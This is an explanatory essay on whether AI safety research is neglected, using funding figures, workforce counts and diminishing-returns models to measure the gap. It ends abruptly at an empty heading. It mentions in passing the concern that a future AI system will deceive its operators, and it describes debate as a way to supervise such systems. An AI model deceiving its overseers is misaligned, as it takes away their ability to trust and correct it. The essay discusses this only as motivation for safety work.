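# Is AI Safety Research Neglected or Oversubscribed? How to Measure the Gap

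## What it means for safety research to be neglected or oversubscribed

AI safety research is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. For about a decade, people in the field have argued that it is neglected, meaning that it gets less money and fewer people than the problem warrants, so anyone who adds more of either will do an unusual amount of good. By 2026, people were also complaining that the field had far more applicants than places and more money than its funders had time to give away.

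Evidence from 2026 supports both complaints. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likened AI companies' investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside what they spend on more powerful systems. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that it made offers to only 5.7% of applicants to its summer round. Yet when it opened applications for winter 2027, MATS still called reducing AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in September in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its main constraint was staff time.

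All of these people can be right, because "neglected" always means compared with something, and a field can have plenty of one resource while it lacks another. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

### Safety, alignment and capabilities

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things with fewer resources. One example that ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI publications, leaves out of its count of safety research is a new network architecture that needs less training data. Such a design may help safety indirectly, but it is meant to improve performance.

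Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it deals with supervision, because a person cannot easily correct a system that has more knowledge than she does. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposal, known as debate. A supervisor asks an AI system a question and gets an answer she cannot check. A second system, often a copy of the first, argues against the answer, and the first defends it. The supervisor then judges which system won, which may be easier than judging the answer itself, and her verdict is the training signal.

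Alignment is only part of safety research. A model that does exactly what its user wants will help a user who wants to make a poison. Safety researchers therefore also test whether models can produce instructions for dangerous chemicals, and they build safeguards for cases where training fails.

Some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is both safety and capabilities research. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, lists a much-cited RLHF paper as safety work, under the heading of weak control over what a system does. But people will also pay for a model that follows instructions. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and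 attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice. Those 1,777 preprints could reasonably be seen as a sign of a booming safety field or as work on an ordinary product technique.

### The narrow and broad senses of "safety"

In the narrow sense, safety research deals with misaligned or catastrophic behaviour by advanced AI. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a definition of this kind to sort 69,290 conference papers. It covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva put papers on discrimination or privacy in a separate ethics class, and papers on the robustness of ordinary models in a reliability class. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, uses nearly the same boundary and calls it "inherently fuzzy".

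The broad sense of safety research also covers fairness, reliability and explainability. ETO counts research on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world use, so a paper on biased training data or noisy inputs qualifies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broader definition, the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They would include privacy-preserving machine learning and policy research, while ETO leaves out most of the former and much of the latter.

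The estimates depend heavily on the definition of safety. With narrow definitions, Silva finds that safety made up 6.4% of the papers at ten conferences in 2025, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 6.1% at three. *Brainrot* (2026), with a broader definition and a similar set of conferences, finds about 12%. These surveys also differ in other ways, but Silva allows a cleaner comparison because it counts safety and ethics papers at the same conferences. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers, so counting ethics as safety roughly doubles the size of the field. In 2020 there were 34 and 318, so it makes the field about ten times larger. Including ethics also lowers the apparent growth from 2020 to 2025 from 38-fold to about sevenfold.

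At the high end, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The narrow count at three conferences is 585 for the same years. Much of that gap must come from the far larger pool of articles that ETO searches, so the difference in definitions explains only part of it.

People argue about the definition for reasons that have little to do with counting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, describes safety and ethics as separate traditions with limited contact. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a broad definition would lead people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that identifying the field with extinction risk will put off people who do useful safety work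 for other reasons. Silva objects more sharply that the narrow definition determines whose injuries count as catastrophe and whose count as mere bias. The study still uses that definition because AI companies' own safety rules do.

These are good reasons for wanting a broad field, but weaker ones for using a broad count to decide whether catastrophic risk gets enough attention. The largest group of papers in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh deals with noise and outliers in data (no doubt partly because they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align"). Another hundred such papers would do little to address the worry that a future system will deceive its operators. But a broad count does work as an upper limit for alignment, which is a part of safety and so must get less than safety as a whole. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research*, a 2026 briefing first written for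 the French administration, uses it that way.

### How the claim of neglect arose

The claim that AI safety is neglected dates from a time when hardly anyone worked on catastrophic risk from AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has made AI grants since 2015, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from its staff. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in an interview that people at the time found the funder's interest in AI "really weird" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The funder reasoned that a small chance of an enormous outcome justified the attention. Much of the early work was closer to philosophy than to engineering. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy account for 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026.

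In 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that the world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on advancing its capabilities. It also estimated that about 300 people worked directly on those risks. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* gives the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending as roughly 1,000 to 1.

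When the field was small, a few groups made up much of it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds nine safety papers from 2019 at the conferences it covers, and five of them had a tie to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The count misses some ties, but it is clear enough that the share of papers with ties has fallen, and anyone who measures the field by listing its well-known organisations will now miss most of the papers.

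Funding has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about twenty times 80,000 Hours' estimate of global spending in 2020, though the two figures cover slightly different work. Within effective altruism, the movement that shaped much of this early giving, the label "neglected" has begun to shift to other subjects. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* applies the term to the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the concentration of human power, all of which it places outside traditional AI safety.

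### Four comparisons behind one word

Safety research is tiny compared with capabilities work. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that worldwide safety funding is below 1% of the equity that frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, raise in a year, and that there is at most one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers. Safety research would still be small if a different definition changed these figures tenfold. But the ratio alone doesn't show what the right ratio would be. Airlines spend more on fuel than on maintenance, for example, and that doesn't mean their planes are unsafe. The comparison matters most to people who think safety work has to reach certain results before capabilities reach a certain level, because their concern is how fast one advances relative to the other.

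Safety also looks neglected compared with other global problems, but the gap is shrinking. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, which totals about $1.85 billion with some double counting. If climate giving has stayed where it was, the ratio has fallen to between five and eight. Philanthropy is a small part of what the world spends on climate, so the comparison is a better guide to where donors are scarce than to which problem gets less effort overall. Donors do use such comparisons to turn causes down. Berger told Smith that his organisation does not spend more on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected.

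The need for safety research is much harder to establish. One approach is to check how well current safeguards work. *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that frontier models handle tens of millions of requests a day, so a technique that fails 0.4% of the time would fail more than 100,000 times daily. It gives the standard for civil nuclear power as 0.00001%. The comparison is a little unfair, since most failed requests hurt nobody. It also shows only that the safeguards fall short, which more research may or may not fix.

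The other approach starts from the size of the risk, on which estimates differ widely. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours guessed at a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and acknowledged that some experts said 0.5% and others much more than 50%. People at opposite ends of that range could disagree about whether the same budget is ample or far too small.

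AI safety can look oversubscribed when its funding is compared with the good projects ready to use it. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes critical gaps that have attracted no good applications. A commenter on that post disagreed and named five organisations that could put an extra $10 million to good use. A reply from Coefficient Giving's side gave several reasons a good group might still lack money. Some groups want to depend less on a single funder. Some could do good with more money, but not enough to clear the funder's bar, which is a judgement the funder could revise. Others are still waiting because nobody has had time to review them, which reflects a shortage of staff rather than of projects.

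So "no good projects left" usually means that a particular funder, with the staff it has, found no more projects that met its threshold. Small funds' acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Manifund records that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. An outsider cannot tell from those numbers whether the rest had poor ideas or the fund had too little money.

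For someone deciding where to direct their money or career, all four comparisons are indirect evidence of how much good one more unit of a resource would do.

### Which resource is short

Safety research needs junior researchers, senior researchers, money, computing power, grantmakers (the people who find and assess projects for a funder) and founders. More of one does not make up for a lack of another.

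Many junior researchers apply to work on AI safety, but senior researchers are scarce. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, so it needs nearly one more experienced mentor for each fellow it adds. Funders face the same limit. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving replied that it often hires generalists straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

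Money can buy computing power, and the amounts are no longer trivial. MATS offers fellows on its technical tracks a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing, so the computing budget can be two and a half times the stipend. Coefficient Giving says it encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries so they can compete for staff.

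Grantmakers are so few that each one matters a good deal. Coefficient Giving expected a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warned that with one fewer hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because it had too few applicants. By mid-October, Manifund notes, its careers page listed no open roles, though people could still register interest, so a real shortage in May can leave no vacancies to apply for in October.

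Funders now look most openly for founders. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new safety organisations. Manifund lists the available funding as $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders already work at frontier AI companies. If they come from those companies' safety teams, the new organisations will grow partly by reducing the staffing that Olson found so thin.

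## How crowding affects the value of one more researcher or dollar

Donors and job-seekers want to know the marginal value of a contribution, or how much good one more dollar or researcher would do. They can rarely measure this directly, so most arguments about neglect rely on the size of the field, which is easier to find out. If few people work in a field, the easy and useful projects are probably still available. The strength of this inference depends on how fast the value of further work falls as the field grows, and on why the field is small.

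### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for this is a framework that Coefficient Giving created and 80,000 Hours put into numbers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
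- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the factors, "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, the marginal value.

If a field gets R dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by a fraction of 1/R. The third factor, neglectedness, is therefore one divided by the size of the field. An extra $1 million adds 2% to a $50 million field and 0.1% to a $1 billion field.

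Importance, tractability and neglectedness must all describe the same problem. Someone who counts every harm from AI under importance, but only alignment researchers under neglectedness, will greatly overestimate the value of additional work. Indirect effort also complicates the estimate. Much of the progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by counting only the people and money aimed at a problem. It accounts for indirect effort by lowering the problem's tractability score, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Under this method, a company that improves its models' behaviour for commercial reasons lowers the tractability score of safety research but doesn't change its neglectedness score.

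*Against neglectedness* argues that the framework's middle terms are uninformative because they cancel, so any other quantity could take their place. That is true of the algebra, but splitting a quantity into parts is still useful if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The essay also points out that the formula fails when nobody works on a problem, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

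*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* suggests a simpler version that replaces the percentage term with a curve showing how much of a problem each extra dollar solves. Crowdedness is a position on that curve, so a donor can learn little from the size of a field without also knowing the curve's shape.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Going from $100 million to $200 million would then help only as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

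Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why this might happen in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He treats a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. He assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million, and researchers start with the cheapest. The first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before it but does about the same amount of good.

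Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also worked out what happens if they have no idea and work on every problem at once. One example has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the example, it is worth about a quarter as much. The logarithmic approximation gets worse as the problems run out. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of a unit should halve by that approximation, but it falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

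Some evidence from real fields fits logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals have followed a roughly straight line over time while spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though approvals may have lagged behind spending for other reasons. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found logarithmic behaviour only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. AI safety is a young field, so the square root may be the better guess.

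In all of these curves, the value of the next dollar is proportional to R^(−η). The exponent η (eta) sets how steeply that value falls, with 1 giving logarithmic returns and 0.5 giving square-root returns. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) shows that such a curve results if the quality of opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent and very many poor. The post also notes that Coefficient Giving, under its old name, used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, though it tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking in general.

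Cotton-Barratt commented there that the logarithm still seemed right for hard research breakthroughs, but that a power law might suit research funding. A funder who advertises money will find lots of mediocre research to spend it on.

### What a sixfold rise in funding does

If progress is a·ln(R), where a is a constant, one more dollar adds progress equal to the slope of that curve, a/R. Multiplying this by the problem's importance, B, gives a marginal value of aB/R.

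Suppose a field's funding rises from $50 million a year to $300 million, and each doubling solves another 1% of the problem. At $50 million, an extra $1 million solves about 0.029% of the problem. At $300 million, it solves about 0.0048%, or a sixth as much. With square-root returns, an extra dollar at $300 million would be worth 41% as much as at $50 million, and with an η of 0.375 it would be worth 51% as much.

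Losing five-sixths of the value is minor compared with the differences between some problems. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and it regards a difference of three points or less as a close call. A sixfold rise in funding lowers a field's score by 1.6 points. A twentyfold rise, roughly what the estimates for 2020 and 2026 suggest for AI safety, lowers it by 2.6. A field that was far ahead of the alternatives could still be ahead after a rise that large.

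The estimated value of another dollar also depends on whether R means annual spending or all spending to date. 80,000 Hours uses the annual figure. In the model that Cotton-Barratt uses to derive something very like the three factors, neglectedness is one divided by the total invested to date. The two figures rise together in a field that grows at a steady rate, but after a sudden jump in spending, the annual figure rises by a larger proportion than the total. Suppose a field spends $50 million a year for ten years and then $300 million in one year. Its total rises from $500 million to $800 million, so its next dollar is worth five-eighths as much as before on Cotton-Barratt's measure, compared with one-sixth as much using the annual figure.

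Annual spending is probably the better guide to how stretched mentors and grantmakers are, but total spending to date is better for estimating how many of the easy discoveries are gone. After rapid growth, a calculation from annual budgets will tend to overstate that number.

All of this assumes that importance and tractability stay fixed. If funding rises sixfold under logarithmic returns, the product of importance and tractability must also rise sixfold to keep the value of one more dollar the same. This would happen if both grew about 2.45-fold, or if one doubled and the other tripled. Under square-root returns, the product would need to grow only about 2.45-fold.

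Importance can rise sixfold for some people. If solving the problem means removing a risk of catastrophe, its importance is proportional to that risk, so it is six times as high for someone who once put the risk at 10% and now puts it at 60%. For someone who started at 50%, even certainty would only double it, and tractability would have to triple for the combined increase to be sixfold.

A large rise in tractability is harder to get. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability equals p/ln(y/z), where z is the total spent so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time the total reaches y. Because of the logarithm, a problem's difficulty affects its tractability surprisingly little. Someone might expect even odds of success by the time the field has done 100 times as much work as it has so far. For tractability to rise sixfold, they would have to expect the same odds by the time the field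 has done only about twice as much work as it has so far.

Faster research doesn't necessarily raise the value of the next dollar either. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI changes the returns to research, and finds that the effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are. Suppose AI makes every safety dollar buy m times as much research. Progress becomes a·ln(mR) = a·ln(m) + a·ln(R), and its slope is still a/R. The field gets a one-off gain, but the next dollar is worth the same as before because the extra research has also moved the field further along the curve. To make the next dollar worth more, AI would have to increase the progress made with each doubling of research, perhaps by allowing previously impossible experiments.

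For these reasons, calling a problem the top priority makes little sense without a date. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* uses AI risk as its example. In 2013, the next dollar may have done more good there than anywhere else, but it may have done less after OpenAI brought new funding.

### A formal definition of the research gap

A research gap is the difference between what a topic gets and what it would get if the last dollar did equal good everywhere. With logarithmic returns this is easy to calculate. Say a fixed budget X covers several topics, and the good done in each topic is w·ln(R), where the weight w is the topic's importance times its tractability. The next dollar in a topic then does w/R of good. As long as w/R differs between two topics, moving money from the lower to the higher does more good overall. The best split is the one where w/R is the same for all of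 them, so each topic's share of the budget is proportional to its weight:

R* = X × w ÷ (sum of all the weights)

The gap is R* − R. Here is an invented example with a budget of $100 million:

| Topic | Weight | Funding now | Good done by the next $1 million | Best funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $45 million | 0.133 | $60 million | +$15 million |
| B | 3 | $35 million | 0.086 | $30 million | −$5 million |
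| C | 1 | $20 million | 0.050 | $10 million | −$10 million |

Topic A gets the most money of the three topics, yet it is the only neglected one. Choosing the topic with the smallest budget would mean choosing C, where the next dollar does the least good.

Since the budget is fixed, the gaps add up to zero, so if some topics are underfunded, others must be overfunded. *Everything is neglected* (2026) argues that nearly every cause gets less than it "should", so calling one neglected is uninformative. The post recommends comparing a cause with the realistic alternatives for the same donor, which a fixed budget forces us to do.

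The estimated gap depends heavily on the weights. If A's true weight were 4 instead of 6, its gap would shrink from $15 million to $5 million, and at a weight of 3, A would be slightly overfunded. Nobody knows the weights of real research topics accurately enough to rule out errors of this size.

Even so, large funders try to equalise marginal returns. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) describes this as one of two key frameworks behind Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing. A small donor has no reason to copy the 60/30/10 split. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) notes that small donors may do the most good by giving everything to the single best option, while large funders usually spread their money because returns diminish. In the example, a new donor could give $25 million to A before another dollar there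 did no more good than a dollar given to B.

### Why the formula fails for safety against capabilities

The formula values the next safety dollar at w/S, where w is the weight given to safety and S is safety spending. Capabilities spending doesn't affect that value, even if it grows a hundredfold. Most people who worry about AI think that more powerful systems make safety work more urgent, so they should not use the formula, with one weight for safety and another for capabilities, to calculate the share of AI spending that safety deserves.

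This approach adds up the good done in each field as if the fields were independent. *A formalization of neglectedness and its implications* states the usual assumption that inputs to a field have diminishing returns, but each unit of its output is worth roughly the same. That may be reasonable for malaria and education, but it fits poorly when one field creates the danger that the other is meant to reduce.

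A toy model shows how much this changes. Let C be capabilities spending, and suppose

total good = b·ln(C) − h·C/S

The first term is the benefit of more capable AI. The second is the expected harm, which grows with capabilities and shrinks with safety work. Both b and h are constants. In this model, the next safety dollar is worth h·C/S². If safety spending rises sixfold and capabilities spending stays the same, that value falls to 1/36 of what it was, but if capabilities spending also rises 36-fold, the value doesn't change. So a safety field could grow very quickly without its next dollar losing value.

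The next capabilities dollar is worth b/C − h/S, which is negative once C exceeds b·S/h. Past that point, cutting capabilities spending would do good even if none of the money went to safety. Fixed positive weights can't give this result, because they make every extra dollar at least slightly useful.

A different harm term would give different numbers, and the interaction can also run the other way, because more capable models may give safety researchers better tools and more realistic systems to study. The fixed budget is also unrealistic here. Most people who invest in an AI company would not have given the same money to alignment research, so no one can choose how to split the total. A safety donor can only compare the next dollar for safety with other uses of that dollar.

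### When a small field is a poor clue

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that if the three factors are defined so that they multiply to expected value, they are no longer a rule of thumb, and people probably don't use them that way. Oesterheld lists three meanings that "neglected" has in practice: that more resources would allow more promising work, that society cares about the problem less than the speaker does, and that few resources go to it now. The first is the one that matters, but people tend to measure the other two because they are easier to measure. To estimate the first from these, they then have to guess the scale and shape of the curve that relates them.

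When a field is very small, adding people may raise the value of the next researcher or dollar. The EA Forum's entry *Neglectedness* notes that working on a very new cause can be less valuable because so much has to be set up first. The first people in a field have no mentors, no shared methods and no funder who understands what they do, so the tenth person may well achieve more than the first. *Against neglectedness* adds that finding the easy projects can take a lot of groundwork. 80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are likelier within organisations than across whole problems. It allows that they might occur at very small scales, but has doubts even there, because early work on an untouched problem also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing. AI safety as a whole is now large enough that it has surely done most of its groundwork, but a new topic within it, with two researchers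 and no agreed way to run an experiment, may not have.

Some work is useful only when it is complete. A vaccine that is 90% finished protects nobody, and *Against neglectedness* suggests that AI alignment could be similar if any remaining error is fatal. The last hour of work would then be worth as much as the first, because every hour would be equally necessary. This would be a serious problem for the framework if people knew how much work a solution needed, but for alignment they don't, and that uncertainty brings back diminishing returns. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem that gets solved all at once when spending reaches an unknown threshold. Suppose the threshold lies between $100 million and $10 billion, with equal odds for every doubling. When the field has spent $100 million, another $1 million has a 0.22% chance of solving the problem. If the field reaches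 $1 billion without success, another $1 million has a 0.043% chance. The tenfold increase in spending has therefore cut the value of the next dollar to about a fifth, even though partial progress is worth nothing.

A bigger worry is that other funders may already have taken crowding into account. If the funders in the table correct their mistakes and move to the best split of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, the next dollar does the same good in all three topics. A newcomer who chooses C because it is small then does no more good than one who chooses A or B. A topic with no money would probably be worse than any of them, since well-informed funders would have considered it and passed. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that bad reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good.

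One such reason is a difference in values. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano supposes that everyone else spends money until, by their own values, the last dollar does equal good everywhere. Other things being equal, a person who cares ten times as much as they do about animal suffering will then judge that a dollar spent on it does ten times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere. The same proportion holds for any other multiple.

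Christiano adds that the comparison should be with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still fund it, rather than with society on average. If everyone who funds a cause shares the newcomer's values, K is 1 and the newcomer has no advantage.

The size of AI safety is a fairly good clue to the value of one more researcher or dollar when the comparison is with the rest of the economy, where most investors give little weight to future generations. It is a weaker clue for choosing between topics within AI safety. A single funder with well-known aims provides a large part of the field's money, and a topic may be small because the funder's staff thought poorly of it. But the funder is also short of staff, so it may never have evaluated the topic.

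*Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow investigation of the projects themselves is much better evidence than a count of resources. It criticises 80,000 Hours for listing the US government's $8 billion a year of climate spending as a reason not to work on climate change, arguing that no entrepreneur would avoid an industry merely because it had attracted a lot of investment. Totals also hide how unevenly people are spread across the problems within a field. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, four seemed to focus on factory farming. In the comments, a reply from 80,000 Hours' side said that its overall judgement already rated AI safety and climate change closer together than a naive use of the formula would.

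Christiano agrees that, in principle, a detailed analysis of the actual opportunities always supersedes the rule. But people often have to choose before they can do that analysis. A student who spends five years learning a subject is preparing for projects that don't exist yet. Someone with a thousand possible causes needs a way to decide which ten to investigate. A grantmaker evaluating a specific application has much less use for the rule and should rely mostly on the application itself.

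How good a researcher is may affect their impact more than how crowded the field is. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, which is a bigger difference than the effect of a sixfold rise in funding. Money and people also crowd a field separately, so new funding can make another researcher more useful if the field is short of people.

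### How a deadline changes the curve

In most of Cotton-Barratt's models, someone eventually solves the problem, and an extra dollar only brings the solution forward. In one example, spending on nuclear fusion is $5 billion a year, so an extra dollar brings the solution forward by one five-billionth of a year, or about six thousandths of a second. If fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, that extra dollar is worth about $22. With six times the annual spending and the same odds, it would still be worth more than $3.

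Many people who worry about misaligned AI think safety methods have to work before someone builds a system that needs them. If they are right, a solution that comes a year late may be worth almost nothing. An extra dollar then matters only if it makes the difference between solving the problem in time and not solving it, but in that case it is worth the entire benefit of the solution, rather than the benefit of having it slightly sooner.

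The deadline also means that the formula should use the total that will have been spent by then, rather than the total so far. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion and will have spent $10 billion by the deadline. If the problem's difficulty is as uncertain as in the threshold model, the chance that one more dollar makes the difference between failure and success is a tenth of what today's total would suggest, because another $9 billion is still to come. An extra dollar can therefore have low value even in a field that looks uncrowded, if much more money will be spent later. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will get much more effort in the future, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

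This calculation treats early and late dollars as interchangeable, but they often aren't, because researchers take years to train and some experiments can't start until others have finished. If half of the $10 billion arrives too late to use well, only the other $5 billion counts, and a dollar that arrives in time is worth twice as much as the calculation implies.

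## Counting the people

People in the field usually cite Stephen McAleese's estimates of its workforce, made in 2022 and September 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. In 2022 he put the total at about 400, with 300 doing technical research and 100 working on governance, policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all.

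### How McAleese made the estimates

McAleese started by listing every technical safety organisation he could find, about 70 of them, in a spreadsheet. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then intuitively estimated its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models; 40 at Anthropic; and 31 at METR, a non-profit evaluator. The estimates add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations that had closed.

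He did the same for non-technical work, which often isn't research. The biggest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 FTEs. Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has 20.

McAleese then plotted the total for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve. On the technical side, an exponential curve fitted best, with growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% in FTEs. On the non-technical side a straight line fitted well, and he gives growth of about 30% a year. (A straight line has no constant percentage rate, so this is presumably an average.)

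These rates are lower than the two totals imply. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires growth of 40% a year overall, with 26% for technical work and 71% for the rest. The difference is partly because McAleese's second count included organisations that the first had missed.

The 21% figure has a different problem because the model gives every organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded. It therefore counts 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010. The technical total nearly doubles from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016 because OpenAI and four academic or non-profit groups enter at their 2025 size. A commenter who was around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

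Under this assumption, hiring by an existing organisation never counts as growth, so the 21% mostly measures how fast people founded organisations. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily after its founding, which gave 28% a year.

Estimates for 2026 rest on less evidence. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's totals to about 1,400 FTEs in May 2026. Annual growth of 40% would give roughly that number, whereas the fitted rates would give about 1,280. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that even 1,400 was probably too low, because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics. The grantmaker also called McAleese's model "weird", but had no newer number.

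A proper recount began in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes several weeks of work on behalf of MATS to find every safety organisation and its headcount and annual spending. Its author expected MATS to publish the results later in the year. The work relied almost entirely on public information, so it may have some of the same gaps as McAleese's count.

### Who the list leaves out

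An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who does safety work. Many people do safety work at places that don't use the label, including some who do little else. McAleese agreed that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second.

80,000 Hours' 2025 profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes the same criticism and estimates, without showing a calculation, that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. The estimate covers more than misaligned AI, so it is higher partly because its definition is wider.

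Another commenter noticed that McAleese keeps raising his figures for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese usually discovers people years after they start, he is probably undercounting the present by 50–100%, which would put the technical total at 900 to 1,200. But the switch to constant headcounts also raised the older figures, so the true undercount could be smaller.

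McAleese's count may miss some people at companies, because it includes only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes contribute. But the four AI companies on the technical list account for only 90 of the 600 FTEs. Doubling all four figures would raise the total by 15%, so they would have to be too low by much more than a factor of two for the true total to be in the thousands.

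Part-time work could matter more. Someone who spends a third of the week on new alignment methods and the rest on ordinary language-model research should add a third of an FTE to the count, but adds nothing if they don't belong to a listed organisation. Three thousand such people would amount to 1,000 uncounted FTEs.

The list also overcounts in places. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter were relevant to the governance of very advanced AI.

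Whether to include support staff may matter more than any of these corrections. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated for 80,000 Hours that 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He put another 800 in complementary roles but was very unsure of that figure. The combined 1,200 is more than McAleese's total for almost three years later, so someone comparing the two could conclude that the field had shrunk.

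### The academics

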